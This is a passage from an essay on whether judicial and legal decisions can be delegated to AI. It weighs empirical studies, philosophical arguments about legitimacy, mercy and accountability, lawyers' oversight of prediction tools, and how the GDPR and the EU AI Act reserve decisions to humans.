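The claim of superior wisdom is also harder to defend in the war crimes case. If the judges thought that a sympathetic defendant deserved a different outcome, they did not say so in their reasons, which suggests that they either didn't know what had influenced them or didn't think they could defend it. The claim is stronger in the damages case, because a judge who gives an injured person full compensation is pursuing a recognisable idea of fairness. But lawmakers who cap damages have usually considered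 that idea and rejected it, so she is also overruling them.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, make the label "formalist" more precise. In six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to decide by justice, while the humans balanced the two. So the models' rigidity came partly from the instructions, and they lacked the ability or inclination to weigh law against justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, helped somewhat.

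This is probably the best current evidence that judging involves something models don't do. Defenders of human judges should still be careful with it, because all three models have successors and nothing in the study suggests that models can't be trained to balance law against fairness. Anyone who opposes AI judges because they are rigid would have to welcome one that was flexible.

### Reasons that someone answers for

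If a machine learns to balance and rules as well as any judge, Avery's hard problem is whether law made by machines can keep the legitimacy of law made by people. He collects several arguments that this is a problem. One, which he takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, is that a court owes the person who loses more than a correct result. Avery's example is a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. The court owes her a hearing from someone who will consider what she says and give her reasons they are prepared to stand behind. A machine cannot stand behind the reasons it prints, so even a correct ruling by a machine leaves her without something the court owed her.

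Posner's first objection to AI judges is that it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives are the actual basis for its decisions. However, Spamann and Klöhn found much the same problem in human judges, whose opinions dwelt on a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions. The objection would therefore disqualify many human judges too.

The argument is stronger if it is about what happens after a judge gives her reasons. Even if she is wrong about her own motives, she has to defend what she wrote. Lawyers can challenge it, colleagues can dissent, and bad rulings may damage her reputation. Changing a model's settings after a bad ruling may prevent the next one, but it does not mean anyone has answered to the woman who was fined.

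This argument requires less human involvement than one might expect. The judge must understand and endorse the reasons but need not have written them. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes "simulated judgments", in which a language model contributes to the opinion while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control" and responsibility. A judge who has worked through such a draft and could defend it without notes has made its reasons her own. Avery mentions Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, who asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and pasted the answer into a judgment. He said that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same paragraph, so this use seems fine. The tenancy ruling signed unread does not meet the requirement, because the judge could not answer a single question about it.

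Avery also cites an argument by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, which I find harder to dismiss. They say that in a democracy, whoever passes judgment under the law ought to be subject to it too. The judge who evicts the tenant could herself be evicted, sued or imprisoned, but a machine could not. This may matter because the exposure makes judges more careful, though a sufficiently careful machine would meet that concern. It may also matter for equality, because people who live under a law should not have it applied to them by something that isn't subject to it. More accurate models would not weaken this second reason, but it will do little to persuade someone who doesn't already care about that sort of equality.

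Avery's other main argument, taken from Joshua Davis, is that moral judgment requires a conscious point of view. On this account, a machine that only manipulates symbols cannot recognise a reason as binding on it. Davis may be right, though Avery acknowledges that science does not understand consciousness well enough to be sure what has it. But the machine discussed here gives the right rulings, so its lack of consciousness does not affect them. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the court owes a litigant a *conscious* judge, and the most natural support for that is the claim about answering for reasons.

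### Does the public have to see it as law?

Avery's own contribution is an argument from how people react:

1. Part of what makes something law is that people respond to it as law. They feel that it has some claim on their respect, which the philosopher Donald Regan called law's "halo".
2. People respond less in this way when they know that a machine produced the text, even if the words are identical.
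3. So a text that a machine produced may not be law in the full sense.

To support the first premise, Avery imagines two identical Pink Lady apples, one that strikes you as food and one that doesn't. He thinks a reasonable observer might conclude that the second is not an apple. I doubt it. Most people would suspect a problem with the observer. Law does depend on human attitudes more than apples do, since a statute that everyone ignored for long enough would hardly be law. But having a somewhat lower opinion of a ruling is very different from ignoring it.

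Avery supports the second premise with experiments. Participants read a ruling about the permitted use of a public park. In one version the court worked alone, in another it used AI for research, and in a third it delegated both research and drafting to AI and merely approved the result. The ruling's text was the same in all three. Participants gave the third version markedly less moral authority, thought it less able to influence people's moral beliefs, and connected it less with social norms. The drop was smaller when the court used AI only for research. A parallel experiment with statutes produced the same ordering. Avery notes that such studies are few and rely mainly on surveys with modest samples.

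Even if larger studies confirm the effect, it supports less than he needs. If people rated a ruling lower when told that a woman had written it, that would show that the public was prejudiced, not that women cannot make law. Anyone using the survey against machines has to show that the lower ratings are justified, which the ratings alone can't do. The ratings might also change as people get used to AI. And the same argument would count against using AI for research assistance, which also lowered the ratings but which hardly any new legal humanist wants to forbid.

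Judges could also protect the halo by keeping quiet about their use of AI. Posner expects them to rely on it more and more behind the scenes without always admitting it. If only public perception mattered, this would solve the problem, yet it seems worse than open use. The judges of one American appeals court seem to want human judgment both in fact and in appearance. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces an opinion in which Judge Edith Jones responds to a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in an election case. She quotes a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and adds that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing it either.

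Whether authorship matters depends on the kind of text. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, let Claude write the summary of their study for a Columbia Law School blog, edited it lightly and said so at the top. Readers of a summary want to know what the study found, and they have no complaint if the summary is accurate. The tenant might reasonably care who wrote her ruling, but because of what the court owes her rather than what other people say in a survey.

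### Mercy and imagination

In a later lecture, summarised in the UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, Brennan-Marquez distinguishes mercy from justice, which gives people what they deserve. Mercy is undeserved by definition, and legal rules cannot fully explain it. He therefore argues that even if machines can make outcomes more just and consistent, the merciful part of judgment will be far harder to automate.

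The claim that mercy is difficult to automate can be made stronger. Suppose a system reduces the sentence of every first offender who is caring for a sick parent. Lawyers will soon cite the pattern, and the next such offender will have something close to an entitlement. The system is then applying a rule with an exception, and she no longer needs anyone's mercy. Adding randomness wouldn't help, because a lottery isn't merciful either.

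But human judges face the same dilemma. A judge who is always lenient in the same circumstances has also created a rule, and one who is lenient only when she feels like it treats similar offenders differently. The 45 percent gap between the two war crimes defendants could be due to mercy or bias, and we can't tell which from the decisions alone.

A better version of the argument from mercy might appeal to standing, the authority to forgive. A bank can forgive a debt because the debt is owed to it, but a stranger can't, even if he is right that the debtor deserves forgiveness. Similarly, a president or governor can pardon on the public's behalf. A machine might identify exactly the people whom a merciful judge would spare, but someone with standing would still have to spare them. This argument would hold even if the machine's choices were perfect. However, it covers only punishment and pardons,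 and doesn't apply to most civil cases, because a judge who excused a tenant from six months' rent out of mercy would be giving away the landlord's money.

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar in Toronto, starts from the ideal of the imaginative judge in Nussbaum's *Poetic Justice*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), she wants judges to know the law and to have certain "inherently human virtues", which lead them to recognise each party's individuality and dignity, learn from their own emotions and use their imagination.

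Smuha thinks generative AI, which can mimic some human qualities, could make judges better at this. For example, a judge who has heard thirty eviction cases this month might ask a model to retell the thirty-first from the tenant's side, and notice something she had stopped seeing. But she could also take the retelling as a substitute for listening to the tenant. Smuha says the effect depends on how people design and use the system, and she recommends "frictional" designs, which presumably make it harder to accept an output without thinking.

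Her ideal leaves open why the virtues matter. Judges may need imagination because it leads to better rulings, but then a machine that ruled equally well without it would make it unnecessary. Or the tenant may be entitled to have somebody try to imagine her situation, which a machine cannot satisfy by ruling correctly. Only the second reason supports reserving judgment to humans.

### The case for letting machines decide

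Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, put the opposite view in his 2019 essay *Chief Justice Robots*. He argues that we should assess a judge by the result rather than the process that led to it. He imagines a program that regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions, where experts assess how persuasive the opinions are. If its operators can also protect it against hacking, Volokh argues, we should in principle accept it as a judge, even if no human judgment lies behind its opinions. He reasons that persuasive opinions are also most of the evidence we have when we assess human judges.

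In 2019 this was a thought experiment. The title of a 2026 paper by Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, reports a result roughly like the one Volokh imagined, though for answers rather than judicial opinions. Posner also says AI opinions can be hard to tell from human ones.

Persuasiveness, however, is an advocate's skill. A good barrister can write a convincing judgment for either the tenant or the landlord, and so can a language model. Reading one opinion at a time, the experts would not notice a program that slightly favoured landlords across ten thousand cases. Volokh could reply that they wouldn't notice such a bias in a human judge either, and the war crimes experiment supports him, since nothing in those opinions would have revealed the pattern. That is a good reason to check human judges' decisions statistically too, but it is also a reason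 to distrust the test.

His essay is most useful as a challenge to explain what else a litigant gets from a human judge if a machine's opinion is just as good. The reply that a human writes a better opinion may soon be false, but two others are possible: a human judge has to answer for the decision, and is subject to the same law as the litigant.

Human judges are inconsistent, which makes the challenge harder to meet, because equality before the law seems to require that similar cases have similar outcomes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a well-known study in which the share of favourable parole rulings fell during each session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Critics have pointed out that the order of the cases was not random, so hunger may explain less of this pattern than popular accounts suggest. The same paper cites Eren and Mocan, who found that juvenile judges in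 Louisiana gave longer sentences after unexpected defeats of the state university's football team. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence, and finds that the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

A court that switched to machines would still have to choose one, and the choice could matter a great deal. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Either system would have been consistent,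 but the official who approved its purchase would have decided a disputed point of contract law for the whole jurisdiction, probably without knowing it. When human judges disagree, an appeal court can at least see both answers.

Some cases are also so close that neither answer is more correct. A machine can't be more accurate than a judge in these cases, and consistency matters less than usual because no two cases are close in quite the same way. Posner jokes about such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Even a coin flip by a named judge gives the losing side someone to argue with.

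Alarie's argument is the most uncomfortable for new legal humanism, because it compares AI with having no legal help rather than with a human judge. In *Superjustice* (2026), he and Samuel Becher consider what legal institutions should look like if AI removes the constraints that have always made justice scarce. The argument is that expert legal judgment is so expensive that most people go without it. AI could make it cheap, so institutions that insist on human experts leave people without help they could have had. The first premise is hard to dispute. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Without a machine, many of them would have no help at all, and a human judge's capacity for mercy does little for someone who never reaches the courtroom.

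A defender of the *riserva umana* can accept much of this. Cheap advice, drafting and negotiation would help most of those people without giving a machine the power to decide, and Alarie himself thinks some things in a courtroom should stay human. The harder case is when both sides prefer a quick ruling from a machine. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for private disputes, and Posner thinks AI adjudication may gain ground there first, rather than in the courts. If the tenant can have a machine's decision by Friday or a judge's in fourteen months, she may sensibly choose Friday. An argument based on what the court owes her doesn't obviously forbid her to waive it, but that argument does count against a landlord who writes the choice of a machine into the lease before any dispute arises.

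## What must an AI tool be like for a professional's decision to remain their own?

A professional's decision is her own if she can defend it without citing the software, and if facts the software missed could have changed her mind. Whether she meets these conditions depends on the tool and the office she works in, as well as on her.

Suppose a lawyer represents a roofer who is suing a developer for €100,000 in unpaid invoices. The developer says the roof leaks and offers €35,000 to settle. A trial would cost the roofer €10,000 whether he wins or loses, and for simplicity he would owe nothing else if he lost. The lawyer's AI tool predicts a 70% chance of losing. If that is right, a trial is worth €20,000 on average (30% of €100,000, minus €10,000), so the roofer should take the offer. At a 55% chance of losing, the trial and the offer would be worth the same. If the tool overstates the risk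 by more than 15 percentage points, a lawyer who relies on it will wrongly advise the roofer to settle.

The roofer, as the client, decides whether to settle, but the advice must remain the lawyer's own. *Trust Me* quotes the American rule that lawyers must abide by a client's decisions about the aims of a case, and adds that clients can't choose well without advice.

### Conditions that someone can check

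*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she is in command of her own attention and actions) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). Pascuzzi's conditions for effective control do not include fitting intentions.

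Nobody can inspect an intention directly, but a client, a regulator or another lawyer could check most of the following.

| Condition | Claim it serves | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Both | The vendor built the tool for insurers pricing thousands of claims, and the lawyer uses it on one |
| Known error rates | Both | Nobody knows how often clients with a 70% score went on to lose |
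| Traceable outputs | Judgment | The screen shows 70% and no cases |
| Visible uncertainty | Judgment | The tool gives a bare 70% whether it has four similar cases to go on or four thousand |
| Record of the output | Responsibility | Two years later the lawyer remembers "about 70%", and the vendor has replaced the model |
| Competence | Both | The lawyer has never estimated a client's chances without the tool |
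| Time | Judgment | Her firm allows ten minutes per file |
| Access to the material | Judgment | She sees the tool's summary of the file but not the file |
| Authority to depart | Both | She may advise against the tool, but her firm cuts her bonus when she does |
| Reasons in her own words | Both | When the client asks why his case is weak, she says that the tool gave 70% |
| Notice | Responsibility | The client thinks that the estimate is hers |
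| Contestability | Both | The client produces a new document, and nobody reconsiders the advice |

Error rates are the hardest of these to get. The 70% means what it appears to mean only if clients with that score have lost about seven times in ten. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that lawyers lack such evidence about where a given tool fails on a given task, so a lawyer can certify that she reviewed the output without anyone knowing whether her review was effective. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 permits lighter checking when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, but it leaves lawyers to gather that evidence.

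A small firm can't realistically do that. Telling a real 70% from a real 55% takes several dozen decided cases with similar scores, and the firm may try three building disputes a year. By the time it had enough cases, the vendor would have changed the model, possibly without changing its name. So the vendor or, better, someone independent has to do the testing. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, cites research by Masha Medvedeva showing that the high accuracy scores of prediction systems should not be taken at face value. She also points out that language models predicting judgments work from the facts of cases that courts have already decided. The roofer's case may depend on whether the roof leaked before the developer's electricians walked over it, which no court has yet determined.

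Some tools report which features contributed most to a prediction, such as the court or the size of the claim. McBride says these reports explain statistical significance but don't provide a legal justification. The lawyer would get more from a list of similar judgments. She might find that most of the losing builders had no signed handover certificate, while her client has one. She is using the list to form her own view, so it doesn't have to explain how the tool arrived at 70%. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that generative tools often reveal little about their sources, and cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders, who represent defendants too poor to hire a lawyer, doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

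A 70% chance of losing expresses uncertainty about the trial, but the lawyer also needs to know how uncertain the 70% is. The advice for 70% still holds if the range is 60% to 80%, but not if it is 50% to 90%. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) proposes calculating a language model's confidence from its raw scores for the words it produces, so that the system can decline to answer when confidence is low. Declining would sometimes be useful, but those scores measure how likely the model is to produce one wording rather than another. Somebody still has to test whether high scores go with correct answers about leaking roofs.

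Competence has to include some practice at working without the tool. McBride argues that people cannot evaluate outputs by the standards of a practice they no longer engage in, and a lawyer who has never estimated a client's chances herself won't notice when the tool's estimate of 70% is implausible. She also has to understand the tool. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists five American ethics opinions and guides that direct lawyers to learn what generative AI can and can't do before using it for clients. It argues that false output is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. If so, a lawyer who files an invented precedent can hardly claim that she couldn't have foreseen the error.

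Authority to depart from the tool serves both claims, because it is unfair to hold someone responsible for advice she wasn't free to change. A lawyer who carelessly ignores the tool should be as liable as one who carelessly follows it, but she needs protection from penalties for the disagreement itself. These penalties can be subtle. A firm might require a memo only from lawyers who advise against the tool, and after writing a few, most would probably start agreeing with it. McBride describes a Shanghai system for criminal cases that can alert its users when a draft judgment deviates from the approach in earlier similar cases. The alerts could help a judge who has overlooked something, but if her superiors also saw them, she might start writing her judgments to avoid them.

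Requiring reasons in the lawyer's own words is the closest available check on whether she wanted to do the job. Like a judge who adopts a machine's draft, she need not have typed every sentence, but she must be able to explain the advice. The best test is a conversation, since a chatbot can write a statement that passes for her own words. Employers can also make the right intentions more likely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers can't stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that people oversee better when the work is motivating and they can see that their contribution matters. Approving sixty predictions a day gives a lawyer neither motivating work nor a way to see that her contribution matters.

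The roofer needs to know that a tool contributed to his advice, partly so that he can ask about it. He may also object to its use, since *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* warns that case details sent to a commercial provider may lose attorney-client privilege. He can contest the advice fairly easily, because his lawyer can reconsider it even if she can't examine the model. Contesting a decision is harder when a public authority relies on the system. Gentile (2024), in *Human Law, Human Lawyers and the Emerging AI Faith*, notes that courts have no established standards for reviewing the data and algorithms behind such "artificial law". The roofer can also get a second opinion, but if the other firm subscribes to the same tool, he may pay again and get the same 70% figure.

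### Hildebrandt on text, code and data

In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) treats contestability as part of what law is, whereas lawyers often treat it as a protection for whoever loses. Hildebrandt, a professor in Brussels who studies law and technology, starts from the fact that legal texts use open terms such as "reasonable" and that the wording alone can't settle what a text means. People can therefore always contest an interpretation, and whoever ends the dispute must give reasons for their own. Under the rule of law, an independent court does this, not the government that wrote or applied the rule.

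Computer code works differently because a programmer has to remove ambiguity before a program can run. Her example is an insurance contract that automatically raises a driver's premium when the car detects a certain level of fatigue. Whoever set the threshold interpreted "risky driving" for every later case. In her terms, code folds enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke. If the developer's contract with the roofer withheld payment whenever a sensor in the loft registered damp, the roofer could still sue and argue that a burst pipe had caused the damp, but only after the money had stopped, and the term itself would make no exception for burst pipes.

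People wanted to fix the meaning of laws in advance long before computers existed. Hildebrandt recalls in *La “reinvenzione” del metodo giuridico* that Justinian banned interpretation of his compilation to keep control of the law. The ban failed, as Bartolus' inventive commentary shows. A ban on interpreting code might work better, since the program runs whether or not anyone comments on it.

She objects to systems that learn from data because nobody can train them on the future. These systems rely on future cases resembling past ones, so, in her phrase, they scale the past and freeze the future. She adds that predictions change the behaviour they predict, which is a danger with the settlement tool. If lawyers settle every case that the tool gives a 70% chance of losing, courts will never hear the three in ten that would have won, including any that would have changed the law. The vendor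 will then train the next version on a record with fewer such wins.

This argument is weaker against generative tools. Lawyers have always predicted from past cases too, and a language model produces text that people can interpret and dispute. The lawyer can also ask it for a reading of the contract that no court has adopted. Hildebrandt says that data-driven systems can only extrapolate from the past and cannot rethink earlier interpretations. That claim is too strong if a lawyer can get a useful new argument from such a system. But her objection still applies to a bare score, which contains nothing to interpret.

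Hildebrandt takes the term "distant reading" from the literary historian Franco Moretti, who used statistics to find patterns across more novels than anyone could read. In distant reading, software stands between the reader and the text, and its output is a proxy for what the reader has not read. Hildebrandt wants lawyers to keep reading the underlying texts closely instead of merely checking the output, but she doesn't want them to reject such tools.

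Her research project, COHUBICOL, also produced a classification of legal technologies based on thirty systems, datasets and papers. COHUBICOL's *FAQs & methodology* (2022) defines code-driven systems as those that don't learn from training data, such as expert systems, and data-driven systems as those that do. It separately labels systems as automation or support. For each system, the researchers compared the makers' claims with what the makers could substantiate, and considered how using the system might change the way people bring about legal effects such as a contract or a judgment.

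The roofer's lawyer is using a data-driven support tool. That label is useful, but it describes what the makers intended, and the program would still be called a support tool if she forwarded every score to clients unread. A buyer can learn more by asking Hildebrandt's questions about which problem the tool solves, whose problem that is, which problem it leaves unsolved, and which new one it creates. A prediction tool might solve an insurer's problem very well, because an insurer with four thousand claims only needs to be right on average, but the roofer has only one claim.

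### When assistance becomes substitution

Suppose the lawyer reads the file before opening the tool and puts the chance of losing at 50%. A trial would then be worth €40,000, which makes the offer too low. The tool gives 70% and lists similar cases. Most differ from hers because of the handover certificate, but in several the builder lost over an email admitting a fault, and she notices that she had skimmed past a similar email from her own client. She raises her estimate to 60%, which lowers the value of a trial to €30,000, and advises the roofer to accept unless clearing his name matters more to him than the money. She tells him about the tool and saves both estimates.

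A colleague with sixty open files enters the same case, pastes the 70% into a template letter recommending acceptance, and signs it. Her advice is the same and probably just as good. But when the roofer asks whether his certificate helps, she doesn't know that he has one. Like the judge who signed the tenancy ruling without reading it, she has taken responsibility without exercising judgment.

A lawyer who uses an AI tool is still judging if something in the file that the tool missed could change her advice. If only a different score could change it, the tool has replaced her. This is a better test than whether the tool influenced her, since a tool can also influence a lawyer who judges for herself. Even a search engine has some influence. COHUBICOL gives the example of a lawyer whose search results lead her to a different idea of the law than she would have formed by reading all the relevant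 cases. A firm could apply the test by putting a decisive document into a practice file and seeing who notices it. Counting how often lawyers disagree with the tool is a poorer check, because a good lawyer with a good tool will rarely need to disagree.

Hildebrandt similarly asks whether a human decision still counts as automated if the person doesn't really understand it or has no power to deviate. She also warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, can erase the difference between automation and assistance. Martínez García (2024), in *El jurista del dato*, describes the same shift as a change in how lawyers see themselves. A lawyer who sees law as a machine rather than a text becomes an operator who fits into the mechanism instead of a reader. The colleague with the template is an operator in this sense, though with sixty files she may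 not have had much choice.

Substitution is harder to spot when the tool writes a first draft. McBride says that a system that does this is bound to have some effect on the final document. Suppose the tool drafts the whole advice letter, recommending that the client accept €35,000 and giving four sound reasons. The lawyer can check each reason and still miss that the letter never mentions a counter-offer of €45,000 or payment in instalments. Much of a draft's influence comes from such omissions, which checking the text for errors does not reveal. Drafts by junior colleagues have the same effect, but a senior lawyer can ask a junior what else they considered, and different juniors leave out different things.

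The simplest remedy is for the lawyer to write down her own estimate and the options she sees before looking at the output. Designers can make the tool withhold the 70% until she has entered a figure. McBride mentions such "cognitive forcing functions" as a way to prompt reflection. A lawyer in a hurry could still enter 50% every time without making an estimate.

### Do the conditions cost more than the tool saves?

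*Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that spending significant resources to verify each response largely defeats the purpose of using language models, which is to save resources. *From Process to Evidence* calls this the "verification-value paradox". In the settlement case, the tool saves the lawyer no reading time if she has to read the whole file anyway.

One reply is that lawyers will check the tool's work anyway. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that they now verify AI-generated briefs because the risk of sanctions, malpractice claims and damaged reputations outweighs the effort of checking. That may hold for court filings, where an opponent or a judge can look up an invented precedent, but it doesn't carry over to settlement advice. If the roofer accepts €35,000 because of a bad prediction, the case ends and nobody finds out what a court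 would have done, so the lawyer has less reason to fear a penalty for not checking.

Whether checking is worth the money depends on the stakes. Say that reading the file takes six hours at €200 an hour, or €1,200. If the true chance of losing is 50%, a roofer who accepts the offer gives up €5,000 on average. The reading pays for itself if it has at least a 24% chance of uncovering such a mistake, which seems plausible in a disputed building case. If every sum in the dispute were a twentieth of the size, the mistake would cost him only €250, and the reading could never pay for itself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* allows for this by saying that not every setting requires the same level of knowledge or power. For very small claims, it would be more honest to offer the client a cheap estimate labelled as automated than to add the signature of a lawyer who hasn't read the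 file.

Good testing would also reduce the work of meeting these conditions, which is heavy today partly because each lawyer has to start from scratch. A bar association or court could test a tool once for everyone and repeat the test when the model changes. Lawyers could then spend their time on the kinds of case where the tool does badly.

The cost objection is harder to answer if the tool is very good. *Trust Me* predicts that AI systems will become both more reliable and more opaque, until lawyers can no longer double-check them. It argues that relying on a reliable but opaque system need not be wrong, and compares refusing to do so with a doctor rejecting a demonstrably reliable diagnosis on a hunch. But even a well-tested estimate of 70% is an average over cases the tool can't tell apart, so the lawyer can improve on it whenever the file contains something that nobody entered into the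 tool.

If the tool has read the entire file too, the lawyer has less to add. She might treat its prediction like a surveyor's measurement and use her own judgment only to decide what to do about it. That makes sense when the client is a roofer torn between the money and his good name. A client who wants only the larger expected sum can decide whether to settle by simple arithmetic. *Trust Me* would still have the lawyer take responsibility for the advice, and some clients would value that. But reservation of judgment also requires her to work through the case herself, and it is hard to say what this client gets for the extra €1,200.

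## How far do laws reserve decisions to judges and lawyers?

Few laws go as far as advocates of new legal humanism want. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits some fully automated decisions but has large exceptions. The AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to step in. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 does reserve judicial decisions to humans, but it doesn't specify what happens if a judge lets a machine decide anyway. Colombia's Constitutional Court offers a stronger remedy because it treats the question as a matter of due process.

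| Rule | Judgment, responsibility or presence? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Judgment by default, but under the exceptions a human may come in only afterwards | Complaint to a regulator, court action, compensation, fines |
| AI Act, recital 61 | Judgment, but recitals aren't binding | Nothing by itself |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Presence of a person who is able to intervene | Fines, once the duties apply |
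| Law 132, Article 13 (professions) | Judgment in part, since human work must outweigh the machine's | None stated |
| Law 132, Article 14 (public bodies) | Judgment and responsibility | None stated |
| Law 132, Article 15 (courts) | Judgment | None stated |
| Colombia, judgment T-323 of 2024 | Judgment and responsibility | Another court can set the ruling aside |

### When a score is the decision

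Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

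Where an exception applies, software may make the decision, but a person must be available to hear a complaint about it. Article 22 alone would not stop a country from letting software rule on rent arrears, provided a statute authorised it and the tenant could have a person review her case afterwards.

The word "solely" also leaves room for evasion, because a bank could have an employee click "refuse" whenever the computer recommends it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries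 she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court rejected that last point. Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's software did that automatically. On the effects, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the score is itself an automated decision.

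The Court also had a practical reason. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

On this reasoning, the score would still be the decision even if a bank employee looked at every application, as long as the employee nearly always followed the score. New legal humanists should like this test because it depends on how people use a tool, not on what its makers call it. But as a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. Oddly, the same score might stop being a decision if banks began to ignore it more often. The agency, which bears the legal duties, may not know how often they do.

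OQ also did not win the right to have a person assess her credit. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes scoring as "permitted only under certain conditions", and the judgment left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German statute authorised it. The Court's February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was more useful to people in her position. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the data to reach that result, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, a regulator or a court must see the material and weigh the competing interests.

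A breach of Article 22 can lead to compensation and to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The remedies are weaker against a court, because data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. A tenant whose judge signed a draft without reading it would have to raise the matter on appeal. She could argue that signing without reading is not real human involvement, and guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities support her, since they say a token gesture doesn't count. But she would first have to prove that the judge hadn't read the draft.

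### Judicial AI as a high-risk use

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete case. It also includes similar systems for arbitration and other alternatives to court. Maffei quotes recital 61, one of the Act's introductory explanatory passages, which treats these systems as high-risk because they may significantly affect democracy, the rule of law and the right to an impartial judge. The recital exempts purely ancillary work such as anonymising rulings. Under the recital, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and the final decision must remain a human-led activity.

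This recital states clearly that judgment is reserved to humans. However, recitals only help courts interpret EU legislation and create no duties of their own, and none of the Act's articles repeats the statement.

A provider (the company that develops or supplies a system) can also show that a system on the list isn't high-risk. The exception covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work. It never covers systems that profile individuals. A program that corrects the grammar of a finished judgment clearly qualifies. Summarising the tenant's evidence before the judge has opened the file may count as preparatory work, but the provider would have to show that the summary doesn't materially influence the ruling, which would be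 hard if it is the only part of the file she reads.

Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended use, which leaves a gap for chatbots. Maffei describes Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT as high-risk systems when courts use them. That seems hasty, because their makers sell them for general use and not specifically for deciding cases. A judge who privately asks a chatbot about a tenancy may therefore fall outside rules that would cover a specialised court product. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general system to a high-risk use can itself become the provider, but it would be strange for a court to take on a provider's duties because one judge used a chatbot.

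Lawyers are mostly outside the list too. The roofer's lawyer isn't a judicial authority and doesn't work on behalf of one, so her settlement tool is not high-risk merely because she uses it.

### What Article 14 requires

The Act's current rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

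For the tenancy judge, this means that the system must come to her in a form that enables her to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, for example by knowing whether it retrieved a precedent or made it up;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, which matters more for a factory robot than for a draft ruling.

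All of these are abilities, so the provider has complied even if the judge could have overridden all forty drafts but signed them unread. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but a court could do this without ensuring that anyone weighed the evidence. Maffei finds the *riserva umana* in Article 14 read together with recital 61, but most of the support comes from the recital. Article 14 by itself requires a capable person to be present but allows that person to do very little.

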